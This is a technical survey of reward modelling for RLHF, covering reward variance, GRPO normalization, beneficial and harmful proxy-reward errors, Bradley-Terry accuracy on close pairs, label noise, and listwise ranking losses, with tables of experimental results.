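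| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

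A different reward model came first for each of the three smaller policies. For each of the three larger ones, the model with the highest RewardBench score came first, although its lead in the last row is within the noise. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest rise in its own score with every policy, but it produced the smallest rise in gold reward for four of the six.

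### What changes when the algorithm normalizes rewards

Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. GRPO also divides by the spread of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for one prompt's responses. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group mean is equivalent to RLOO up to a constant factor, so the division is what changes the objective. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division, so the theory of reward variance applies to it directly.

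Under GRPO, the shrunken gold reward should no longer slow training. Dividing all the scores for a prompt by a thousand also divides s by a thousand, so the advantages are the same as under the gold reward, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to s. With two responses per prompt, dividing by s leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

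Razin and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GRPO, using two responses per prompt. They included the public reward models and the three smaller policies, but not the shrunken gold reward. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was clearly best for Pythia-1B, raising the gold reward by 0.131, compared with 0.067 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was slightly ahead for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, and all four reward models were about equal for Llama-3.2-1B SFT. The best reward model can therefore still depend on the policy. Gap sizes had almost no influence on these updates, so this is probably because each reward model orders some policies' responses better than others'.

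When good responses are so rare that reward variance is low, normalization can't help much. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyze problems with one correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. If the policy gives the correct answer with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). They prove that the ordinary gradient's size is at most a constant times this variance, so the normalized gradient's size is at most a constant times the square root of the variance. Both shrink to zero as p does. In the simple one-logit policy, when p falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the gradient toward the correct answer becomes 250 times smaller without normalization and 16 times smaller with it.

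A finite group of responses often gives the policy no learning signal. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of N responses contains both successes and failures as $1 - (1-p)^N - p^N$, where p is the probability that a single response succeeds. For p = 0.001 and N = 16 this is 1.6%, so the policy learns nothing from the other 98.4% of groups. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that a group in which every response is correct is just as uninformative.

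Normalization also has a drawback when the reward is noisy, so with learned reward models it mostly replaces slow training with noisy training. After normalization, a prompt whose responses get nearly equal rewards has as much influence as one whose responses get very different rewards. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the minimum noise in the normalized gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance, other things being equal. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dropping the division improved results with dense, noisy rewards of the kind that Bradley-Terry models give, but made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards. Using exact rewards on mathematics problems, Ge and colleagues found that normalization helped a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and had no clear effect on a 7-billion-parameter one.

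### Harmful, harmless and beneficial errors

Reward variance measures a reward model as a whole, while *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues, examines the effects of individual errors. The analysis assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, and a policy that computes each response's logit as a weighted sum of that response's fixed features. When the features of different responses don't overlap, this policy reduces to the earlier one-logit policy.

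| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response outscores the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to produce it |
| A common bad response scores above average but below the best | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| A response has the wrong score, but one below the starting average | Usually harmless, unless it is actually the best |
| A response that is very rare at the start has the wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
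| A common mediocre response scores too low | Can be beneficial |

The third row follows from the equation for the logits. The average proxy reward never falls in this setting, so a response that starts below average always has a negative advantage. It therefore matters little whether an awful answer scores −1 or −0.5. The exception is when the response shares many features with others that score well, because updates to those responses also raise its logit.

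Errors on rare responses are harmless because the update multiplies each advantage by the response's own probability. Suppose the proxy and gold rewards differ by at most Δ, and only on responses with total starting probability $p_0$. Shang and colleagues prove that the policies trained on the two rewards stay within a distance ε of each other up to time T if

$$p_0 \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

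where distance means the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses, and B is the length of the longest feature list, treated as a vector. The time limit is important. With B = 1, each extra unit of training time lowers the permitted starting probability by a factor of about 22,000.

The case that reward errors can be beneficial rests on a theorem about training getting stuck. The theorem applies to a setting with one best response, one mediocre response and several bad ones, whose features don't overlap. If the best response starts with a small enough probability p, training on the gold reward takes time at least of order $p^{-14/13}$ to get close to the best attainable reward. If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response the lowest score, the time is at most of order $p^{-1}$. The difference between the two times grows without limit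 as p shrinks.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the guaranteed ratio between the times grows only as the thirteenth root of 1/p. Making the best response a million times rarer raises the ratio by a factor of 2.9. The result also holds only under narrow conditions. If the rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, the mediocre response must start with at least 92% of the probability and the best one with less than one in a million.

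Shang and colleagues' simulations with these rewards show that the effect occurs in many more cases than the theorem covers. The mediocre response starts at 50%, the best one at 5%, 10% or 15%, and three bad responses share the rest. In the 5% case, the average reward starts at 0, so each response's logit initially changes at a rate equal to its probability times its reward. That rate is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best response and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response gains so much that the probability of the best one falls, reaching about 2% by the time the mediocre one has 90%. The policy then stagnates, because most of its responses get the same reward and the best response is too rare to gain quickly.

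If the proxy instead scores the mediocre response at −1, the average reward starts at −0.9 and only the best response is above it. The best response's logit rises at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, all the other logits fall, and the policy goes straight to the best response. Going by the starting variance, we would have expected the gold reward to do better, since its variance is 0.82 and the proxy's is 0.19. The gold reward's variance collapses only later, when the policy has concentrated on the mediocre response.

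Overlapping features can change this result. If the best and mediocre responses have opposed features, the policy may never reach the best one. If their features are similar, learning the mediocre response can help the policy reach the best one, and penalizing it may prevent the policy from ever doing so. A nearly correct proof therefore probably deserves some credit, while a polite refusal may not.

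Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with 96 responses per prompt. Each prompt had two formatting constraints. One reward gave half credit for each constraint met, and the other gave credit only when both were met. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one. The all-or-nothing reward taught both in only about half the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. The policy learned some pairs of unequal difficulty quickly with partial credit but failed to learn them without it.

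These runs suggest that a policy can get stuck even when the algorithm normalizes rewards. Once every response satisfies the easy constraint, partial credit gives rewards of 0.5 or 1, and all-or-nothing credit gives 0 or 1. After normalization, both schemes produce the same advantages. Any lasting harm from partial credit must therefore come from earlier in training, when the policy moved toward responses that satisfied only the easy constraint.

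### Errors at the top, early and late

Zhang and colleagues prove in *Chasing the Tail* that errors on the highest-scoring responses carry the most weight, however rare those responses are at first. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on rare responses hardly matter. Both are right, because the first result describes the final optimum of training with a KL penalty, while the second describes the path of training over a limited time.

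Suppose one kind of bad response makes up one in a million of the starting policy's output, and the reward model scores it one point above everything else. With β = 0.05, the KL coefficient in Razin and colleagues' main experiments, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of this kind of response by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which raises its probability to 99.8%. But those experiments sampled only about 50,000 responses per run, so the chance of sampling this kind even once is about 5%, and the policy can't learn directly from the high score unless that happens.

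The KL divergence gives a rough idea of when such errors start to matter. To put half its probability on a set of responses that started with 10%, a policy must diverge by at least 0.5. The minimum is 1.6 for responses that started with 1%, and 6.2 for those that started with one in a million. Under the assumptions of *Chasing the Tail*, the share of the optimal policy's output that comes from the starting policy's top 1% of responses rises gradually, from 1.6% at a KL divergence of 0.04 to 9.5% at 1.30 and 63% at 3.61. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that a proxy with errors at the top can look acceptable while the divergence is small.

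The two analyses also treat mediocre responses differently. Zhang and colleagues assume that the proxy's scores have the same distribution as the gold reward's, which excludes errors that simply lower one response's score. In the example with rewards 1, 0.8 and −1, such an error can help even at the optimum. With β = 0.2 and the best response starting at 5%, the optimal policy under the gold reward still writes the mediocre response 79% of the time and earns an average of 0.84. Scoring the mediocre response at −1 raises the average gold reward to 0.999, but it also raises the KL divergence from 0.67 to 2.99. Training on the gold reward with a lower β would achieve the same result. At the same KL divergence, no proxy's optimal policy can earn a higher average gold reward than the gold reward's own optimal policy. A beneficial error therefore saves training time or compensates for a KL penalty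 that is too strong.

Razin and colleagues found that less accurate reward models with high variance raised the gold reward faster in the first epochs, but policies trained with more accurate ones typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. A developer who plans a short run close to the starting policy should therefore care most about how well the reward model separates common responses. Errors at the top of the ranking matter more in a long run or one with a weak KL penalty.

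Rare responses can become common well before the policy samples them often, because language models generalize. When features overlap, Shang and colleagues' equation for the logit of y becomes

$$\frac{d\,\text{logit}(y)}{dt} = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(r(z)-V\big)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle,$$

where φ(y) is the feature list of y and the angle brackets measure how similar two lists are. Every response with an above-average score raises the logits of responses that resemble it. Suppose a reward model slightly favors longer answers and the policy almost never writes very long ones. Rewarding the longer of its ordinary answers makes long answers more likely in general, and after many updates the policy may regularly write answers of a length that the reward model's training data barely covered. The errors that were harmless at the start are now errors on common, high-scoring responses. Zhang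 and colleagues describe the standard remedy as collecting fresh human feedback periodically during training, which keeps the reward model's data close to what the policy currently writes but is slow and expensive.

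## Whether Bradley-Terry training neglects differences among the best responses

Reward models trained on pairs seem less accurate when both responses are good. The cause may be the Bradley-Terry loss, scarce data, noisy labels or scores too coarse to separate similar responses. The evidence points mainly to the data, and label noise limits how much any change of loss can help.

### Accuracy by quality and by score gap

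Few researchers have measured how a Bradley-Terry model's accuracy varies with response quality. The most direct measurement is in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic. The paper considers only comparisons in which the reward model scored both responses above a threshold, and finds that accuracy fell as the threshold rose. It suggests three reasons: sophisticated responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contains few very good responses, and two high-scoring responses will usually have similar scores.

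Because the best responses have similar scores, accuracy would be lower among them even if the model were equally reliable at every quality level. If true quality and the model's score are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.71, the model orders 75% of random pairs correctly, but only about 62% of pairs in which both responses are in its top-scoring tenth. A fairer test would compare accuracy at different quality levels while holding the score gap fixed, but published results of that kind are hard to find.

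The Anthropic researchers plotted accuracy against the score gap between two responses. A model trained only on helpfulness data came very close to the logistic curve, which predicts 73% accuracy at a gap of 1 point. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. Small gaps therefore reflected real uncertainty, at least on average over all levels of quality. But the researchers also report that their models become less well calibrated at higher scores, which similar scores alone wouldn't explain.

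*Beyond the Binary* (2024) reports a much smaller test, in which three annotators sorted 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions matched human preferences about equally well whether the two responses were hard or easy to distinguish. The model did much worse on prompts with several valid answers.

### What the loss does with close pairs

*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) objects that the Bradley-Terry loss handles all pairs uniformly, however much the two responses differ in quality. The labels are uniform in this sense, but the corrections aren't. Let $g^*$ be the true score gap between two responses and g the model's current gap. Averaged over the labels, training pushes g by

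$$\sigma(g^*) - \sigma(g) \;\approx\; \sigma(g)\,\big(1 - \sigma(g)\big)\,(g^* - g).$$

The factor in front of the error is 0.25 when the gap is zero, 0.105 at 2 points and 0.018 at 4 points. The same small error therefore gets a correction 14 times as strong on a pair with no gap as on a pair 4 points apart. For a given gap, the correction is equally strong at the top and the bottom of the list, whereas LambdaRank would make it stronger at the top.

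The Bradley-Terry loss rises very little when a model misorders a close pair. Exactly reversing a true gap of $g^*$ raises the expected loss by $g^*\tanh(g^*/2)$. This is 0.005 for a gap of 0.1 and 2.7 for a gap of 3, more than 500 times as much. When a model can't fit every pair, training therefore tends to leave the close ones misordered. If the best responses are close in quality, it looks as if training neglects them, but the model is just as likely to misorder equally close pairs among the worst responses.

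The network's internal representations also affect the size of an update. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, derive this for the usual design with a final linear layer. If $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the lists of numbers that the layer receives for the chosen and rejected responses, the size of its gradient is exactly

$$\big(1 - \sigma(g)\big)\,\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert.$$

If the model gives two responses equal scores and their representations are 1 unit apart, the gradient is 0.5. If it already orders them correctly by 2 points but their representations are 5 units apart, the gradient is 0.6. The resulting change in the score gap grows with the square of the distance, so halving the distance makes the change four times smaller. Xie and colleagues found that gradients for the whole network also grew with distance among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors.

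Training may therefore only weakly correct a model that prefers a proof with one wrong line to an otherwise identical correct proof. Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' representations, relative to a running average of that distance. They trained reward models from two base models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Unified-Feedback combines several public datasets, and Skywork is a curated collection. The table gives percentage accuracy on two categories of RewardBench.

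| Base model and data | Reasoning, plain | Reasoning, NormBT | Chat-Hard, plain | Chat-Hard, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 40.4 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 78.7 |

NormBT raised accuracy on reasoning by 3 to 8 points but hardly changed it on Chat-Hard, the category meant to test whether a model can tell great responses from good ones. The distance effect seems to matter for responses that look alike, which need not both be excellent. NormBT also gave higher gold rewards in the one best-of-N setting that Xie and colleagues tested, with N up to 402.

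### How rarely excellent responses meet

In the same table, changing the training data affected Chat-Hard accuracy more than changing the loss. With the plain loss, switching from Unified-Feedback to Skywork raised accuracy by 33 points for one base model and 28 for the other. On Unified-Feedback, none of the loss changes Xie and colleagues tried, including margins and label smoothing, moved it by more than about 5 points. The 40% accuracy after training on Unified-Feedback is worse than guessing, so something in that dataset probably led the models to favor the wrong features. But the datasets differ in many ways, and switching also lowered accuracy on the easier Chat category by 14 and 10 points, so the comparison can't show that good pairs of excellent responses caused the gain.

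Theory also predicts that the choice of pairs will matter. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected Bradley-Terry loss weights the error on each pair by how often the dataset compares it. So although the loss has no explicit weights for rank position, the choice of pairs determines how much each error counts.

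Random pairing rarely compares the best responses with each other. Among 64 responses there are 2,016 pairs, and only 6 (0.3%) are between two of the top four. Another 240 pair one of the top four with a worse response, so a model gets 40 times as many examples of separating the top four from the rest as of ordering the four. If it separated them perfectly but ordered the top four at random, best-of-64 would return a response ranked 2.5 on average, about 2 percentile points below the best. That difference matters only if quality varies a lot within the top four.

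A weak policy makes the problem worse because it may rarely produce an excellent response. If one response in a thousand is excellent, about 200 of 100,000 random pairs will contain one excellent response. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 pairs contains two is about 10%.

Developers can change this by choosing which responses get labeled. Anthropic's researchers collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from their starting model, then 52,000 more from models that used best-of-N with an earlier reward model, most often with N = 16. With a perfect reward model and N = 16, both responses would come from the policy's best 5% in 31% of comparisons, compared with 0.25% under random sampling. The researchers collected another 22,000 comparisons from policies already trained by reinforcement learning, which they updated roughly every week.

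Collecting comparisons only among the best responses can make a reward model less accurate. Pukdee and colleagues define a quantity called connectivity, which is high when any two candidate reward functions that differ on the test responses also differ on the training pairs. In simulations with 16 items, they varied how often the rejected response was a high-scoring one. Strongly favoring either high-scoring or low-scoring rejected responses reduced connectivity, and low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues had found that a Bradley-Terry model trained only on great responses did worse than one trained on the policy's own responses.

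Pukdee and colleagues also trained four linear scoring layers with the same loss, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested them on UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% with Anthropic's dataset to 82.2% with UltraFeedback's own training pairs.

Another way to get fine comparisons is to edit a good response into a slightly better one. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit such pairs. They prove that the model fits whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently, and editing one into the other violates that condition.

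### Noise in close comparisons

Labels on close pairs contain little information. If people prefer the better response with probability P, the number of comparisons needed to establish which one is better at 95% confidence is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,P(1-P)}{(P - 0.5)^2}.$$

| Score gap | Probability of preferring the better response | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 14 |
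| 0.5 | 0.622 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 0.562 | 245 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | about 1,500 |

Halving a small gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the observed share of votes equals the true share. An 80% chance of establishing which response is preferred when the gap is 0.1 requires about 3,100 comparisons. A reward model doesn't need that many for each pair, since it can combine evidence from similar pairs, but the dataset as a whole must still contain enough evidence.

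Misordering two responses whose Bradley-Terry rewards differ by 0.1 usually does little harm, because people would choose the better one only 52.5% of the time. It matters more when preferences understate the real difference, for example because labelers overlook a factual mistake. More labels of the same kind won't fix that. Reinforcement learning may also amplify small gaps. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one response over the other by $e^2$, or about 7.4, even if the gap is mostly noise.

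Weighting the top pairs more heavily amplifies their noise along with their signal. Suppose someone labels each of the 2,016 pairs once, then gives the six pairs within the top four 100 times the weight of the others. Those six labels now have 23% of the total weight. If all the labels are independent and equally noisy, the effective number of comparisons is

$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{(2{,}010 + 600)^2}{2{,}010 + 60{,}000} \approx 110.$$

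The weighted dataset is as noisy as one with only 110 equally weighted comparisons. Collecting 100 labels for each of the six pairs would give them the same emphasis without the added noise, but would require 594 more labels.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same real preference data in different random orders, then averaged the ten score gaps for each pair of responses. In about 25% of the pairs, the average favored the response that the labeler had rejected, and in many others it was close to zero. Some of those labels are presumably wrong, but the ten models may also be making the same mistakes.

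Developers often reduce label noise by discarding close comparisons. Anthropic's researchers kept a comparison only if the labeler expressed more than the weakest available preference, and Wang and colleagues dropped pairs whose average preference was near zero. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes many comparisons between responses of similar quality. If a reward model trained on the filtered data seems insensitive to small differences, the cause may be the filtering rather than Bradley-Terry training.

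### Ties and coarse scores

Even a well-trained reward model can't rank two responses if it gives them the same score. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, October 2026), a study on training policies from ranked lists, used a public reward model to score five responses to each of 3,854 prompts. In 444 of the lists (11.5%), at least two responses had exactly the same score. If ties occur independently, about 3% of pairs next to each other in the ranking are tied.

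The cause was bfloat16, the 16-bit number format in which Haldar and colleagues ran the reward model. It keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 8 and 16 it represents only multiples of 0.0625, between 16 and 32 multiples of 0.125, and between 32 and 64 multiples of 0.25. The median score in their data was 14.56 and the 95th percentile was 36.00, so the scale was coarsest where the scores were highest. A score difference of 0.25 corresponds to a preference of 56% to 44%, which best-of-N should be able to use.

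Rounding does make reward models lose information about the best responses, but this has nothing to do with how the Bradley-Terry loss weights pairs. The loss contributes indirectly because it leaves the zero point free, so it doesn't keep the best responses' scores near zero, where representable numbers are closest together. Computing the final score at higher precision would remove most exact ties, but it wouldn't restore distinctions already lost to rounding earlier in the network.

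Haldar and colleagues instead kept only lists in which every neighboring pair differed by at least 0.5, which left 2,279 of the 3,854. This suited their aim of comparing training methods on clear rankings, but the results provide little evidence about responses of nearly equal quality.

### Margins, ties and ordinal grades

Several changes to the loss keep pairwise comparisons but use more information about each one. The best known is the Llama 2 margin, which replaces the score gap g with g − m. In an example from Lambert, annotators rate the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 2, and m is the difference, 3. When the model's gap is 1 point, the gradient on this pair is 0.88, compared with 0.27 under the plain loss. With the same gap, a pair rated 5 and 4 has m = 1 and a gradient of 0.50.

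Margins therefore shift training toward clearly different pairs, whereas learning fine distinctions requires more emphasis on close ones. Accuracy on Chat-Hard fell with this loss in all three available comparisons, by 1.8 points in the Nvidia experiments described earlier and by 2.9 and 2.3 points in those of Xie and colleagues. A margin can still help reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the score gaps. *ResponseRank* (2025) aims for the same benefit without numerical margins. It uses the Plackett-Luce model to rank whole comparisons by strength of preference, so that stronger preferences get larger score gaps. With a single comparison, its loss reduces to Bradley-Terry.

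Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, instead limit the influence of easy pairs. Their reward model for generated video learned from close comparisons between videos by the same generator and from easy ones between real and generated videos. They report that the easy pairs encouraged it to rely on superficial artifacts, which made it less sensitive to small differences. Easy pairs can have this effect because their gradients, though small, never reach zero. A hundred pairs that the model orders correctly by 5 points have a combined gradient of up to 0.67, which is larger than the gradient from a single undecided pair. Cheng and colleagues replace the gap g on easy pairs with min(g, μ), where μ is the running average gap on close pairs, so an easy pair has no further effect once its gap exceeds μ.

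Annotators who can't choose between two responses also provide information, which developers lose if they drop the pair. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) points to an extension of Bradley-Terry for ties that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds one parameter η ≥ 0, a threshold for noticing a difference:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(g - \eta), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(g - \eta) - \sigma(-g - \eta).$$

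With η = 0.69, a win, a loss and a tie each have a probability of one third when two responses are equally good. The gradient on a tied pair is the predicted probability of a win minus that of a loss, so training on a tie moves the two scores together until they are equal. For two excellent responses, a tie is direct evidence that the gap between them is small. The probability of a win has the same form as the Llama 2 loss with m = η, but here the possibility of a tie keeps the threshold from simply spreading the scores further apart. Cheng and colleagues start from a Bradley-Terry loss with ties but don't isolate its effect from that of their other changes.

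None of these losses depends on whether a pair is near the top or the bottom. Grades for individual responses can supply that information. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a probability distribution over the ratings 1 to 9, taken from the language model's own probabilities for those digits. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the distributions for the chosen and rejected responses, training maximizes the logarithm of

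$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s) \sum_{t < s} p_r(t).$$

The final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Using the most likely rating instead produced many ties and lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points. For example, a response with an 80% chance of a 9 and a 20% chance of an 8 would tie with one that has a 60% chance of a 9, a 30% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 7, although their averages are 8.8 and 8.5.

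An optional second step uses the labels good (ratings of 7–9), normal (4–6) and bad (1–3). The developers tested the method on 500 role-play questions with five to ten responses each. They trained 7-billion-parameter models either on role-play data alone or on an equal mix of role-play and general preference data. "Best-of-N" is the percentage of questions on which the highest-scoring response had been labeled good by annotators. Choosing responses at random achieves 25.5%.

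| Training | Pairwise accuracy, role-play | Best-of-N, role-play | Pairwise accuracy, mixed | Best-of-N, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 70.4 | 48.6 | 73.8 | 51.2 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 71.0 | 49.3 | 75.3 | 53.4 |
| Ordinal ratings | 71.3 | 49.4 | 74.4 | 54.1 |
| Ordinal ratings and quality labels | 72.1 | 50.7 | 75.8 | 55.8 |

With 500 questions, each best-of-N figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the differences in the role-play column could be noise. The full method's 4.6-point gain on mixed data is more convincing, although that method also had extra labels. In a separate test on general benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinal loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 points higher than the same model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

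The quality labels mark a response as good in absolute terms, which no pairwise label can do. But two good responses get the same quality label, so the method still needs comparisons between good responses to rank the best one first.

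## Whether listwise and top-weighted training gives better results

Most experiments with ranked lists train a policy on them without a separate reward model. Fewer train a reward model, and the most useful of these deal with booking dialogues and simulated robots. When a new method beats ordinary pairwise training, the gain may come from seeing more responses per prompt, from a loss that extracts more information from a list than a sum over pairs does, or from weights that focus training on the best responses. The fairest baseline is therefore a Bradley-Terry loss on every pair from the same lists, because then only the loss differs.

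### Reward models trained on ranked lists

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, trained reward models for a system that books hotels, trains and restaurants in conversation. They ranked the dialogues in each training list by an automatic score, which averages two task-completion rates and adds BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference text. They used the same score as the test metric. CASPI, an earlier pairwise method, scored 104.8 when they reran it. RewardNet, which applies the ListNet loss to three dialogues at a time, scored 106.3, and RewardMLE, which applies ListMLE to five, scored 106.4.

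CASPI's loss is RewardNet's loss with two dialogues per list, so adding one more dialogue was enough to raise the result from 104.8 to 106.3. This rise doesn't show that the listwise loss helped, because the comparison has no baseline trained on all three pairs from each triple. Changing the function that turns RewardMLE's scores into probabilities also mattered, raising its result to 106.8, a gain nearly a quarter as large as its lead over CASPI. The test also put little optimization pressure on the reward models, because the policy only imitated recorded dialogues, with more weight on turns that had a higher reward.

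*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison, using reward models for simulated robot arms. A simulated annotator compared two short recordings of movement at a time and judged one better or the two equal. Choi and colleagues used binary search to place each new recording in a ranked list, so 100 comparisons produced a list of about 47 recordings. They trained one reward model with a pairwise loss on pairs from these lists, and another with the ListNet loss on ten recordings at a time.

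Averaged over eight tasks, policies trained with the pairwise reward model succeeded 74.8% of the time after 500 comparisons, against 67.0% with the listwise one. After 1,000 comparisons, the figures were 82.9% and 70.1%. Nearly all of the difference at 500 comparisons comes from a single button-pressing task, where the success rate was 79% with the pairwise model and 18% with the listwise one. The averages over the other seven tasks were 74.2% and 74.0%. At 1,000 comparisons, the pairwise loss did better on six of the eight tasks, and its average was 6 points higher even without the button-pressing task. The listwise loss may have done worse because ListNet needs a numerical grade for each item. Choi and colleagues spaced the grades evenly by rank, so the model had to fit gaps that nobody had measured.

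The ranked lists themselves had a clearer benefit. All the reward models in the table below used the pairwise loss and 500 comparisons. In the last row, the model outputs the Bradley-Terry strength $p_i$ instead of its logarithm, which widens the gaps in reward between the best recordings.

| Training data and output | Success after 300 epochs | Success after 5,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, log strength | 40.4% | 56.7% |
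| Ranked lists, log strength | 45.9% | 74.6% |
| Ranked lists, strength | 74.8% | 81.0% |

Training on lists raised the success rate by 5 points in short training and by 18 in long training. Part of this gain may come from extra training, because the lists supplied about eleven times as many pairs as there were comparisons. Stretching the top of the scale added 29 points after 300 epochs but only 6 after 5,000, so it seems mostly to have made up for too little training. Developers of language reward models can't copy the method directly, because all the recordings for a robot task can go into one list, whereas each prompt needs its own list and rarely has 47 responses.

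In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) compared the two kinds of loss using a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to rank three, four or five images of a robot's progress in a single request. They trained one set of reward models on these rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss, and another on all the pairs the rankings imply with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows success rates averaged over three tasks.

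| Images per ranking | Plackett-Luce | Bradley-Terry, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 54% |
| 4 | 58% | 60% |
| 5 | 54% | 48% |

Only one of the nine comparisons on individual tasks had a p-value below 0.05, and correcting for multiple tests raised it from 0.045 to 0.405. But with five runs per setting, standard errors on individual tasks reached 22 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Training on the same number of separate pairs gave 55%, so longer rankings had no visible benefit here either. Katkuri and colleagues also cite Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that splitting rankings into pairs worked better in practice than fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the same rankings. Zhu and colleagues showed that the Plackett-Luce fit should be more efficient in theory.

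### Policies trained on ranked lists

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes it possible to train a policy with a ranking loss. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Solved for the reward, the formula gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two scores. DPO therefore uses the first term as the policy's own score for a response and minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on these scores. When a prompt has more than two responses, developers can replace this loss with other ranking losses.

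*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) did this with eight responses per prompt, sampled from a language model with 770 million parameters. A reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, compared every pair of responses, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue.

*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) also used eight responses per prompt. The labels came from ArmoRM, a public reward model, not from people as the title suggests. Each list included the two best and two worst of nine available responses. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) scored eight responses per prompt with a smaller public reward model.

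All three studies include the all-pairs baseline, so their win rates fit in one table. Each column has its own opponent and judge, so win rates can be compared only within a column. In the Liu columns, PaLM 2 judged the policies' outputs against reference texts. In the Zhou columns, GPT-4 judged them against the dataset's preferred responses. The Zhao column averages four tests against the starting policy.

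| Loss | Liu and colleagues, summaries | Liu and colleagues, dialogue | Zhao and colleagues, 0.5B policy | Zhou and colleagues, 0.5B policy | Zhou and colleagues, 1.8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, one pair | – | – | 57.1 | 28.3 | 47.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 | 58.7 | 33.9 | 56.2 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 67.2 | 42.1 | 59.7 | – | – |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 35.7 | 55.1 |
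| All pairs with NDCG weights | 68.3 | 47.9 | 58.8 | 35.6 | 63.0 |
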